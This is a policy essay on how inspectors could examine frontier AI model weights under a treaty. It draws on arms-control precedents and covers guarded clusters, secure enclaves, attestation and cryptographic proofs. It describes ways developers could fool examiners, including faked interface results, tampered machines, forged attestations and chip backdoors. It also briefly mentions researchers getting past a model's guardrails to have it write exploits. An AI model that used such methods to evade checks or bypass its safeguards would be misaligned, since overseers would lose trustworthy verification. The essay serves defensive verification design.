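Arms-control negotiators dealt with the fear of espionage through managed access, which lets the inspected side shield unrelated secrets while answering the inspectors' question. During a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may remove papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to a sensitive area. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift one corner of a cover or let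 an inspector look in from the doorway.

The duty to offer other evidence is the part most worth copying. A developer that wanted to keep its training documents secret could cover the text but show the documents' token counts, hashes and order in training. The examiners could then choose 300 documents at random to read in full. As with sampled outputs, that would be enough to be fairly sure of finding at least one document of a forbidden kind if that kind made up 1% of the data.

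Nobody has tested the chemical weapons rules in a real dispute. In the treaty's first 25 years, no state requested a challenge inspection. The IAEA has more experience. Its Additional Protocol allows managed access to protect commercial secrets, as long as inspectors can still do what they need to give credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

The gas centrifuge is a closer parallel to weights, because its design is a valuable secret. A centrifuge enriches uranium, and anyone who learns how to build a good one is much closer to a bomb. In the early 1980s the IAEA and several countries with the technology agreed that inspectors could enter the centrifuge halls within two hours of asking, a limited number of times a year. The inspectors can look for suspicious changes to the pipework and measure the uranium in the pipes without seeing inside the machines.

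That works because making bomb-grade uranium leaves physical signs outside the centrifuge. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at a data center would find no physical traces separating permitted from prohibited computations. Examiners therefore have to compute on the weights, though managed access can still protect a developer's other projects, its offices and much of its data.

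### The laboratory inside Rokkasho

Japan's Rokkasho plant shows how inspectors can do detailed technical work inside a site they don't own. It was designed to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from spent nuclear fuel. The IAEA counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, so a 1% measurement error could hide 80 kilograms a year, enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors therefore need many precise measurements quickly, and flying every radioactive sample to Austria would take too long.

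The IAEA and the Japanese safeguards authorities therefore set up a joint laboratory in the plant. Analysts from both organizations work there on samples that arrive from the process through pneumatic tubes. The obvious way to cheat is to send the laboratory the wrong liquid, so the IAEA also monitors the automatic sampling equipment. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the broader practice, in which inspectors measure material on site, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. At Rokkasho, inspectors began checking the layout during construction, while they could still see the pipes.

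An AI agreement could use the same timing for a developer that releases a new model every few months. The developer could build a permanent examination room, and inspectors could check its walls, wiring and power supply before anyone closed them up. A permanent room would also spare both sides from arguing about the setup each time.

Analyzing weights on site differs from the IAEA's work at Rokkasho in two ways. The IAEA can check the on-site laboratory's work by sending some samples to Seibersdorf, but sending even one copy of the weights elsewhere would defeat the purpose of working on site. The examiners would instead have to bring in test cases, such as public models with known histories, and check whether the room's machines gave the right answers. A developer that watches a new descent test may also learn how to beat it, whereas Rokkasho's operator learns little of use from watching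 a standard plutonium measurement.

### The centre that reviewed Huawei's code

Britain spent a decade on a similar problem with software. In 2010 Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury. Huawei owned and paid for the centre and employed its reviewers, who held British security clearance. From 2014, a board led by the head of Britain's cybersecurity agency oversaw their work and published annual reports.

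With access to the source code, the reviewers uncovered a serious sign of poor engineering that outsiders probably couldn't have found. The board's 2019 report described one version of the software for a mobile base station that contained 70 full copies of the same encryption library, in four different versions. Old copies of such libraries can contain known flaws.

But the reviewers couldn't confirm that the code they read was the code in use. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary file that a product runs. To check for a match, a reviewer compiles the source again and compares the result with the product's binary. The two files can differ for innocent reasons, such as a different compiler version or the date stamped into the file, so the check works only if the manufacturer controls its build process tightly, which Huawei didn't do. More than eight years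 after the centre opened, the board reported that it still couldn't be confident that the reviewed source code was precisely what had produced the software in British networks.

Weights are easier to check than Huawei's software in one respect, because the file that comes out of training is the file that runs, apart from compression. With a commitment and a few hundred sampled outputs, examiners could establish in days whether the weights they inspected were the ones in use, while the centre struggled for years to match Huawei's source code to its deployed software. Training code is more like Huawei's software, because small software differences would again make results hard to match when examiners repeated part of the training run.

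In July 2020 the British government ordered mobile operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The immediate reason was US sanctions rather than the centre's findings. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology, and its replacements would have been harder to assess. An AI developer might likewise allow inspections for years and still lose access to a market for reasons unrelated to what the inspectors found.

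### The New York Times and OpenAI's training data

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI for using its articles to train models without permission. Lawyers for the newspapers in the case had to search OpenAI's training data to find out which articles it had used. OpenAI gave them two virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on hardware that someone else controls. In a parallel case brought by book authors, the reviewers had to work at OpenAI's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet access and in a room with no recording devices.

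On November 14, 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of the machines. Six days later, the newspapers' lawyers told the court in a letter that their team had spent over 150 hours searching since the start of the month. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but not the folder structure or the file names. Without those, the lawyers wrote, they couldn't use the results to show where OpenAI had used the articles, and their side had lost about a week of work by experts and lawyers. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

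OpenAI denied deleting any evidence. It said the newspapers had asked for a change to the machine's configuration, and that this change had removed the folder structure and some file names from a drive meant for temporary storage. The two accounts agree on two facts that matter for designing an inspection. The inspected side's engineers could change the machine, and the examiners could not protect their results from such changes.

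A court was available to hear the complaint, and the lawsuit had no fixed end date. A treaty examination might have only 20 business days, so losing a week would use up a quarter of that time. If the two countries were rivals, few people would believe the loss was an accident.

### What the inspected side controls

In an ordinary on-site examination, the developer owns the machines that run the tests. It could alter them to detect a descent test and output a low similarity score. Trial runs on public models would reveal this tampering unless it activates only for the developer's own model.

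The examiners could also check the large machine with a small one that they trust. A method published by the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds in the 1970s suits this well, because comparing two models mostly consists of multiplying grids of numbers. Suppose the developer's machine reports that grid A times grid B equals grid C. The examiners' laptop picks a random list of zeros and ones, r, and checks whether:

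A(Br) = Cr

If C is wrong, each check catches the error at least half the time, so 20 checks with fresh random lists miss it less than once in a million. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, a full multiplication takes about 2 × 10^12 operations and one check about 6 × 10^8, so 20 checks take about 0.6% as many operations as the multiplication. The check is exact for whole numbers, but with ordinary chip arithmetic it would have to allow for rounding. The laptop would hold pieces of the weights, so it could never leave the room.

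Cankaya proposes a related safeguard, in which a simple trusted device sends work to a powerful untrusted one without revealing the result the developer claimed, so the untrusted device can't fake a match.

The developer also controls how much time the examiners get. Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators already get little time, and on site a slow badge office or a failed cooling pump can reduce it further. The agreement could count only the hours when the examiners can use the room and machines, and let them save their results on a drive kept in a safe with two locks.

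It is hardest to limit what the inspected side can see of the examiners' work. Escorts see the screens, and the machine's owner can record every program that runs, so tests are hard to keep secret. But if the examiners hide their tests, the developer can't tell whether a result contains information it shouldn't. Keeping results very short helps, because a secret test that returns only "match" or "no match" can't reveal much else.

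### How the jointly guarded cluster works

Baker and colleagues call the jointly guarded cluster a trusted cluster. The inspecting body, rather than the developer, supplies the chips and other equipment, secures them physically and operates them. The inspected side supervises their use and controls everything that passes between the cluster and the outside world. The inspecting body therefore does not have to trust the inspected side's equipment to produce correct results, and the inspected side does not have to trust the inspecting body's equipment to keep its secrets inside.

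| | Developer's own room | Jointly guarded cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and software | Developer | Inspecting body |
| Inner room | Developer, with escorts | Inspecting body, under supervision |
| Outer room and communications | Developer | Inspected side |
| Checks on people leaving | Developer | Inspected side |
| Power, cooling and opening hours | Developer | Whoever owns the building |
| Sight of the tests | Developer | Inspected side, unless the two agree on limits |

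The cluster would be a room within a room. The machines would sit in the inner room, and the inspected side would control the outer room, where it could block stray wires and radio signals. Computers leak information through electromagnetic waves, so the outer room may need to be a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks those waves. The inspected side would search people for storage devices on their way out, and its supervisors would check that the monitors display only permitted information. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that someone might bribe a guard, but point out that a developer already runs that risk in its own data centers.

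The inspected side also has to worry about equipment the inspecting body brings in, such as a server with a hidden transmitter. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning monitoring devices and dismantling a random sample, and the two sides could treat servers the same way. Suppose the inspecting body delivers 20 servers and the developer's technicians choose five at random to dismantle, leaving the 15 needed to repeat a segment of training. If four of the 20 contained a transmitter, the technicians would have a 72% chance of picking at least one of them. If only one did, the chance would be 25%. At the earlier price of $40,000 a chip, the five dismantled servers would contain chips worth $1.6 million.

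Inspectors can't take home machines that have held the weights. Shredding the drives is safest. Cankaya describes filling all of the chips' working memory with random data, then asking the machine to return randomly chosen pieces. If it returns them all quickly enough, the memory has no room left for anything else. He estimates that this takes tens of minutes for a group of servers, while wiping their built-in drives takes hours.

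### One building, three clusters

Cankaya goes further, proposing at least three small clusters in a sealed room inside the inspected side's data center. Each cluster would come from a different supply chain, and the inspected side, the inspecting side and a third party would each trust one of them. All the clusters would receive the same inputs, and no result would leave the room unless all their outputs agreed.

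Results leave on an optical fiber that passes through a splitter, a piece of fused glass that sends an identical copy of the light to each side. The splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can inspect it under a microscope. The inspected side also converts the signal to electricity and back into light, which removes any information hidden in the light's color or fine timing.

Disagreements between the clusters can leak information too. A dishonest cluster could deliberately give a wrong answer, and the blocked result would leak one bit to the outside. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter when the machines are working on weights and customer data. He therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum fault rate, with an investigation if the clusters exceed it. The room might need only three server racks, which would make it practical to guard far more strictly than a whole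 data center.

The design suits routine checks better than open-ended forensic work. A short verdict is easy to compare across three clusters. But if the examiners want to run a new program to investigate an unexpected result, someone has to adapt it for three kinds of hardware and make all three produce identical results. That could take longer than the examination allows.

### Why nobody can prove that the chips are honest

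Even if the machines are supplied, the inspecting body may not be able to trust them. A few companies, most of them American, design the leading AI chips. If an international team examined an American model on American chips, Chinese members might suspect a backdoor, a hidden function that changes the result. Yet the team may need those same chips to match outputs exactly.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check such a chip. The developer could convert its code to run on hardware that the inspecting body trusts, and the two sets of results should roughly agree. The inspecting body could model how much power and time a job ought to take and compare that with what the chip actually uses. It could also simulate the chip in software, but one of their interviewees estimated that this would take around 10,000 times as much computing as using the real chip, so it is practical only for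 tiny samples.

Looking inside the chip doesn't rule out tampering either. Cankaya cites researchers who built a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon. Because this adds no circuits and leaves the layout unchanged, the backdoor is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues that found no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could tamper with a chip during design, manufacturing or packaging, and nobody can repair the flaw once the chip is finished.

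Nuclear researchers have spent three decades on the same problem, trying to build electronics that two rival states would both trust for inspecting warheads. They succeeded only with extremely simple chips, according to Cankaya, while an AI chip has tens of billions of transistors.

The jointly guarded cluster makes this problem less important but doesn't solve it. The developer is fairly safe, because a backdoor in the inspecting body's machines can't send the weights anywhere if the outer room stays secure. The inspecting body is more exposed, since a backdoor can falsify results without an outside connection. Running the most important tests on two unrelated kinds of chip seems to be the best available answer.

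The cluster's physical isolation is also unproven. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover physical monitoring in their design, and they note that machines can also send signals through power lines or heat. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as an open research problem. A first cluster could be small, with two servers and a public model. A team of professional attackers from each side could then have a month to try to get a file out or a false result in.

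### At the developer's site or a neutral one

Baker and colleagues place their cluster away from the inspected data center, while Cankaya puts his inside it. At the developer's site, the weights travel only a few hundred meters. The logs, checkpoints and engineers who can explain them are also close by, which helps when a surprising result raises a new question. But the developer owns the building and could hide a sensor in a wall or cut the power to disrupt the analysis.

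At a neutral site, both sides can inspect the building before the machines arrive. But the developer has to send a copy of its weights abroad, which carries much of the same risk as the international vault. The developer's guards would control the outer room, but they would have no police powers if something went wrong, and every extra checkpoint the examiners asked for would need another shipment.

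Some proposals rely on a neutral party to do the examining as well. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal as a trusted third party that inspects everything and shares only its findings, but says it would be extremely difficult to find or create one that all the major powers would trust. A jointly guarded cluster needs less from its host, because each side does its own guarding and the host would mainly have to supply power and stay out.

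A separate building in the developer's home country, away from its data center, seems better than either. The weights stay within the state's borders, the inspecting body can check the building during construction, and a breach would expose nothing else. Scher and Thiergart similarly advise states to build AI data centers apart from other data centers and from sensitive military sites, so that close monitoring intrudes less on privacy.

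Such buildings could come in pairs. While American inspectors watched the missile plant at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, so each government knew that mistreating the other's inspectors would have consequences for its own. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* finds that the parties inspect each other directly in 58 of 61 verification arrangements in two-country treaties, and that inspectors from international institutions get access to broader areas. An AI agreement could try to get both reciprocity and broader access by having the United States and China each host a cluster, with the same floor plan and rules, and sending the international body's staff to work in both.

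## Analyzing the weights remotely or inside an enclave

Any country that hosts a jointly guarded cluster has to admit foreign inspectors and their equipment. Remote analysis avoids most of that, because the examiners send their programs to a machine abroad. The developer might run the programs on its own machine and return the results through an interface. Alternatively, the programs might run inside an enclave, whose hardware should stop the examiners from seeing the weights and the developer from seeing the tests. An interface is much easier to set up, but its results are reliable only if the developer is honest.

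### Interfaces that the developer runs

Developers already sell access to their models through interfaces that accept and return text. A forensic interface would also accept other requests, such as to return the activations in a certain layer, compute a similarity score for two models, or run a short program on the weights. If it accepted any program, it would give examiners de facto white-box access without anyone having to travel.

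Most outsiders can use a leading model only through an interface. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that usually only evaluators with deep ties to a developer, such as those working as its employees, get direct access to the weights. A rival state's inspectors won't have such ties.

The main weakness is that the developer can make up the answers. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what a company could do behind an ordinary commercial interface without customers noticing, including using a smaller model, cutting the text short, or returning a stored answer to a similar question. These substitutions save money, but a developer hiding a treaty violation has a stronger motive to cheat, and a false answer is easier to produce if the examiners want only a number. For example, if they ask how similar the declared model is to an older one and the true score is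 0.998, the developer could return 0.003, and the examiners could not tell from the number alone that it was false.

The developer also reads every request, so the examiners can't keep their tests secret. Evaluators who send test questions this way already worry that the questions will end up in the next model's training data.

An interface could still be useful for screening if inspectors later visit the site. The developer would sign each answer, and the inspectors would rerun the same programs on the weights the developer had committed to. If one of 20 answers was false and the inspectors repeated five at random, they would have a 25% chance of catching it. Repeating all 20 would be better and might not take much longer, because the programs already exist.

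### Attestation, step by step

An enclave replaces trust in the developer with trust in a chip and its maker. The procedure below follows Trask, Messing and colleagues, except for the check of the weights in step 5, which a forensic examination would need to add.

1. The chipmaker burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and the maker publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
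2. One side starts the enclave on a server. The chip creates a temporary key that encrypts the enclave's main memory. As the software loads, each layer hashes the next before handing over control, from the firmware up to the analysis program.
3. The chip signs a report that contains these hashes. The report also includes a random number from the side that asked for it, which proves that the report is new, and a key for a private connection that ends inside the enclave.
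4. Each side checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hashes with the ones it expected. To know what to expect, it builds the software itself from the published source code or asks someone it trusts to do so.
5. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs them, and the examiners upload their tests. A small program hashes the weights and compares the result with the developer's commitment.
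6. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. The enclave runs nothing until both have done so.
7. The enclave runs the analysis, sends the result to whoever the two sides agreed should receive it, and shuts down. The temporary memory key disappears.

The signed hash identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program that copies the weights to a stranger would get an equally valid signature, so somebody has to read the code. The software also has to block logins, because an administrator could otherwise change the program after the chip had signed its hash. Trask, Messing and colleagues describe an operating system with the keyboard, mouse, screen and remote login all disabled.

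When the code is itself secret, one proposal is to let each side black out parts of its code, provided that software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. These functions do simple things, such as adding two grids of numbers, and none can send data over a network.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, a US non-profit, tested this arrangement in 2024 with Anthropic and staff from the British institute now called the AI Security Institute. In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe it as the first practical two-organization test of enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chip. The server, in Microsoft's cloud, paired the H100 with an AMD processor.

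The test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's confidential tests, so neither side put a real secret at risk. A researcher first wrote the evaluation code using mock versions of the model and the data. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code, and the enclave ran the questions through the model and returned the answers.

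The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Most of that time was spent writing and approving the code, and only 71 seconds were spent moving the files, running the model and returning the results. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture. That didn't matter with GPT-2, but a developer would object to revealing the architecture of its own model.

### The Gemini pilot of 2026

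The next pilot used real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) went first, and Singapore's AI safety institute followed.

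AVERI's questions covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that the benchmark group MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's institute brought private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. Google sent the weights into an enclave in its own cloud, on a server with an Intel processor and a single H100. AVERI encrypted the questions, decrypted the answers and had its own staff judge them. Trask, Messing and colleagues don't report any scores, so the pilot shows only that the procedure worked.

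They acknowledge that AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its questions, because Gemini's code depends on Google's private software and replacing that would have been too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted the setup. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because the build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so Google vouched for the enclave as well as owning the model and running the cloud. AVERI could accept this arrangement from a cooperative company, but a rival state probably could not.

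Speed doesn't seem to be a serious problem. Both pilots say the enclave reduces computing speed by less than 5%, but the figure comes from earlier work by Nvidia and neither pilot measured it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured the effect on Nvidia's newer chips and found that a tuned system runs almost as fast with the protection as without it.

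Size is a bigger obstacle, because the Gemini pilot used one H100 and the reference model needs 25. Trask, Messing and colleagues name clusters of enclaves as their next step. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between chips in a cluster could reveal something about a model, even if every message is encrypted.

### Which forensic tests would fit

Neither pilot attempted forensic analysis of weights. Both sent questions to a model and collected its answers, and nobody examined how the developer had trained it. Trask, Messing and colleagues do not describe any check that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google serves to its customers.

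Many forensic tests would suit an enclave well. A test of whether one model was derived from another, for example, is a fixed program that returns one number. Two companies in a dispute over a stolen model could each upload their own weights without the examiners holding either set, as they would if the weights were in a vault. Tests for later alteration have the same form, and so does the test of whether a model saw its data in the declared order. For that last test, the developer would upload its training record along with the weights.

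A forensic test needs stricter control over results than the pilots had. In the Gemini pilot, the examiners supplied a list of questions, and only the model's answers left the enclave. Google didn't have to see those answers because they were the kind of text it already sells. A forensic program reads the weights directly, so the developer has to read the code, read the result, or insist on a very short result. A p-value to three decimal places is about ten bits, so a hundred secret tests would release only about a thousand bits, too few to encode a hundred of the reference model's trillion weights.

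An enclave is poorly suited to open-ended work because examiners need to iterate, and both sides must approve each new program. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, an eight-hour day would allow 17 programs. But the pilot was a friendly exercise with public material, and a government's security staff would probably take days to review a program that reads its country's best model. The examiners also can't look around inside an enclave that has no screen or login. They can practice on a mock model, but it won't contain the oddity they need to investigate.

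MIRI suggests that AI systems could one day carry out evaluations without leaking sensitive data. The examiners and the developer could approve an AI agent and its instructions in advance. The agent would then write and run its own follow-up tests inside the enclave, and only a short verdict would leave it. The examiners would have to accept the verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it, unless the two sides kept a sealed record for a dispute panel. The developer would have to trust that nobody had trained the agent to leak secrets. Neither pilot tested anything like this.

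### Who can stop the run, and who makes the chips

In the procedure used for the Gemini pilot, the only special privilege of the side that starts the enclave is that it can switch the enclave off. It can't read the data or change the program, but it can end an examination that is going badly. The developer can also refuse to approve a program, whoever owns the server. An agreement could set a deadline for approving code and treat repeated shutdowns as a refusal to cooperate. It should also require that both sides receive results at the same time, so that neither can see a result and then claim the run failed.

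Distrust of the chips is harder to resolve. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the system is secure as long as the company that runs the computer and the company that made the chip don't collude. A bank that rents a server from Google can reasonably assume that Google and Intel won't conspire against it. But if Chinese examiners study an American model, the developer, the cloud company and the chipmaker may all be American, and their government may be able to give orders to all three. American examiners would have the same objection to studying a Chinese model in an enclave on a Chinese chip.

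A chipmaker could help the developer cheat, because its certificates are the only evidence that a signature comes from a real enclave. If it certified a false key, the developer could use an ordinary computer to produce a perfect attestation for software that never ran. The lowest layers of the chip's software are also secret, so outsiders can't rebuild and check them. Trask, Messing and colleagues answer that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator of a server can't use them to target one victim. This addresses the risk of a dishonest operator, but not of a dishonest chipmaker.

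Song points out that this type of attestation doesn't cover Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. A developer that runs its model on those chips would have to move it to different hardware for the examination, which would make it harder to match the model's outputs exactly.

### When an attacker holds the machine

Companies designed enclaves mainly to protect customers from a cloud provider's software and staff. They did not promise to protect a server from a determined owner with time and tools. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), research showed that an attacker with physical access could quickly and cheaply defeat the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. SecurityWeek reported that the same research also broke the attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

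Neither Intel nor AMD disputed that physical access affects enclave security. *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats Intel's position that its enclaves are not meant to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD took the same view. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that a real fix requires changes to the hardware, not just a software update. It also notes that machines in tightly guarded buildings are safer, because these attacks require physical access to the server.

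These findings weaken part of the case for the Gemini pilot's design. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that even a provider who physically inspected the memory could not recover the data, but that is too strong as a general claim about current chips.

The weights may also be more exposed in the AI chip than in the rest of the server. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that Nvidia's confidential mode controls which software can read the chip's memory but leaves the weights there unencrypted, because decrypting them for every calculation would be too slow. The Blackwell benchmark paper says that this memory is encrypted. A treaty body should get a written answer from Nvidia, and preferably a laboratory test, before relying on either paper.

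Guarding the building isn't a complete defense. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors.

The threat depends on who has the server. If the inspecting body has it, a dishonest employee or the host government could try to extract the weights. If the developer has it, the weights are no more exposed than before, but the developer could try to extract the signing key, forge an attestation and send back a false "no match". It could also read the examiners' secret tests. A commercial cloud avoids both problems only if both sides trust the company and the country where its servers are. MIRI judges that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

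An enclave therefore works better in addition to a guarded room than as a replacement for one. In a jointly guarded cluster, the guards would keep attackers away from the server, and the enclave would stop an administrator from casually copying the weights while the analysis is running, which split keys can't do. But inspectors would again have to travel, at least to set up and check the room.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

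Cryptography may eventually remove the need to trust the chip. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs a computation on weights that it has committed to, then produces a file that anyone can use to check the result without learning anything else about the weights. A false result has a negligible chance of passing. Examiners can run the check on an ordinary computer without trusting the developer's machines.

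These proofs were impractical for large models until recently. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the most advanced system so far, Anthropic's FlashProve. It has proved outputs of a model with 400.7 billion weights while keeping the weights hidden. The model uses about 16 billion of its weights for each token. On one H100, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second, so 300 sampled passages of 1,024 tokens would take about 46 minutes. But by default, each proof checks only the one token that follows the passage. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

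Solberg's own system proves every token of a reply, including the random choices, for models of up to 32 billion weights. It takes 92.5 seconds on one chip for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. However, its proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. The system therefore suits models that are already public.

Both systems prove the computation of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. The most probable token differs from the ordinary model's at 6.8% to 9.4% of positions in FlashProve's version and at 13.7% in Solberg's. An examiner comparing either version with the ordinary model's outputs would therefore see frequent mismatches, unless the developer agreed to serve the whole-number version to its customers. Song's system avoids this problem by checking random parts of the ordinary calculation within a tolerance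 for rounding. At its default settings, though, a developer could skip almost half of the computation and still pass. With stricter settings, 315 samples are enough to catch a developer that skips half of the computation, and 2,073 are needed to catch one that skips a tenth.

Some researchers have tried to prove claims about training, which is closer to what forensic examiners want. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested proofs of training on models with 125 million to 13 billion weights, and proving time for a 512-token challenge rose from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds across that range. A real training run has trillions of tokens, so proofs at this speed could cover only a tiny sample of it. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's answers to the dataset its developer trained it on, and adds less than 3.3 seconds for models of up to eight billion weights. Like the test of training order, it could confirm a declared dataset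 but not rule out others.

Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate on data it can't read, could hide the examiners' questions and the answers from the developer. The examiners would encrypt their questions, the developer's computer would process them without decrypting them, and only the examiners could decrypt the answers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) reports running an eight-billion-weight model this way on one H100. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, so one pass over 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, took about six minutes. *Cerium* (2025) ran the same model across several chips.

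| System | Largest model | What it establishes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, as Solberg describes it | 400.7 billion weights, about 16 billion used per token | The model's next token after a passage | The weights |
| Sable | 32 billion | Every token of a reply | Nothing reliably |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | Sampled parts of training | The weights and data |
| ZKPROV | 8 billion | A link between a model's answers and a dataset | The dataset |
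| Encrypted Llama 3 | 8 billion | Nothing about which weights the developer used | The examiners' questions |

Encrypted computation would keep the tests secret from the developer but wouldn't stop the developer from using the wrong weights. A proof would stop that, but the developer has to know the test to prove its result. Combining the two would be slower than either, and encrypted computation alone is already too slow for a trillion weights.

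None of these systems proves the result of a forensic test such as the one for descent, but doing so may be easier than proving a long reply. The hardest step in the test is finding the best pairing between the units of two layers. A short certificate can show that no better pairing exists. It assigns one number to each unit so that every possible pair passes a simple comparison. Two layers of 10,000 units have 10^8 possible pairs, so a model with 100 layers needs about 10^10 comparisons. Solberg's system already checks about 7 × 10^11 small facts in a single proof for a 16,384-token text. The mismatch between whole-number and ordinary versions of a model also wouldn't arise if the proof used the stored weights exactly, because a descent test works on the numbers in the file. A research group could try this now on two public models.

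### How treaty bodies use remote monitoring

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that inspectors from international institutions use remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors whom the parties send to each other. The organization that monitors the nuclear test ban, for instance, runs a network of 337 facilities around the world. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for AI that relies mainly on continuous monitoring of computing, with on-site inspection as a backstop.

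One likely reason is workload. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, so it can't keep inspectors at every site, as two states can when they monitor only a handful of each other's missile plants. The figures count what treaties provide for, though, so they aren't evidence that remote monitoring catches more cheating.

The precedent only partly supports remote analysis of weights. A camera or an earthquake sensor records a simple physical fact, and the treaty body usually chooses the equipment and can visit to check it. An enclave has to perform a complicated analysis on a server that the suspected developer controls. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists remote surveillance as one part of the IAEA's system, alongside on-site inspections, environmental sampling, satellite images and tracking of declared material.

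An AI agreement could combine the two without sending a full team to every examination. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests inspecting only randomly chosen chips or racks to check for tampering with the remote monitoring. For enclaves, inspectors could similarly record and seal the servers at installation, run the fixed tests remotely, and return at short notice to open a few machines. A broken seal would justify repeating a test in a guarded room, though it would not prove that the earlier result was false.

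## Obtaining the home state's consent

Foreign inspectors who come to open a sealed server need consent from the developer's government as well as the developer, because the government decides who may enter the country and what they may see. On September 23, 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the UN Security Council to back global safety standards (Swartz, *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks*, 2026). The US president had rejected international regulation the day before, and in June his administration had forbidden Anthropic to give any foreigner access to its best models without a license. A developer may therefore be willing to admit examiners but have no legal way to do so.

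### When looking at a model counts as an export

US export rules can apply even when nothing leaves the country. Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department enforces, a company releases controlled technology if a foreign person inspects something that reveals it or if someone explains it to them aloud or in writing. A release inside the United States counts as an export, called a deemed export, to the country where that person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence. US permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but international organizations do.

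If a team of examiners from five countries views the architecture of an export-controlled model on a screen in California, the developer has exported technology to all five countries, even though nothing has left the room. The developer would need permission for each country, and a single refusal would break up the team. Sending only Americans wouldn't solve the problem, because they would report to the inspecting body, which is itself a foreign person.

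It has been less clear whether weights are controlled technology. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have regulated the storage of advanced weights in every country, with almost no restrictions for a few close allies, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Remote use seemed to fall outside export controls. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no technology or source code, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that reading, an examiner in Geneva could send questions to an American model without a license.

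### The June directive

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department abandoned this reading in a letter to Anthropic. The letter covered Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which was essentially Mythos with added guardrails for public use. Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model, or to give any foreign person access to it, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter followed warnings that researchers had found a way around Fable's guardrails and could get the model to discover unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

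Another law firm, HSF Kramer (2026), reports that the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, and it switched both models off for everyone. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that they "went dark worldwide" for 18 days. An outage that long would cover almost two thirds of a 28-day examination.

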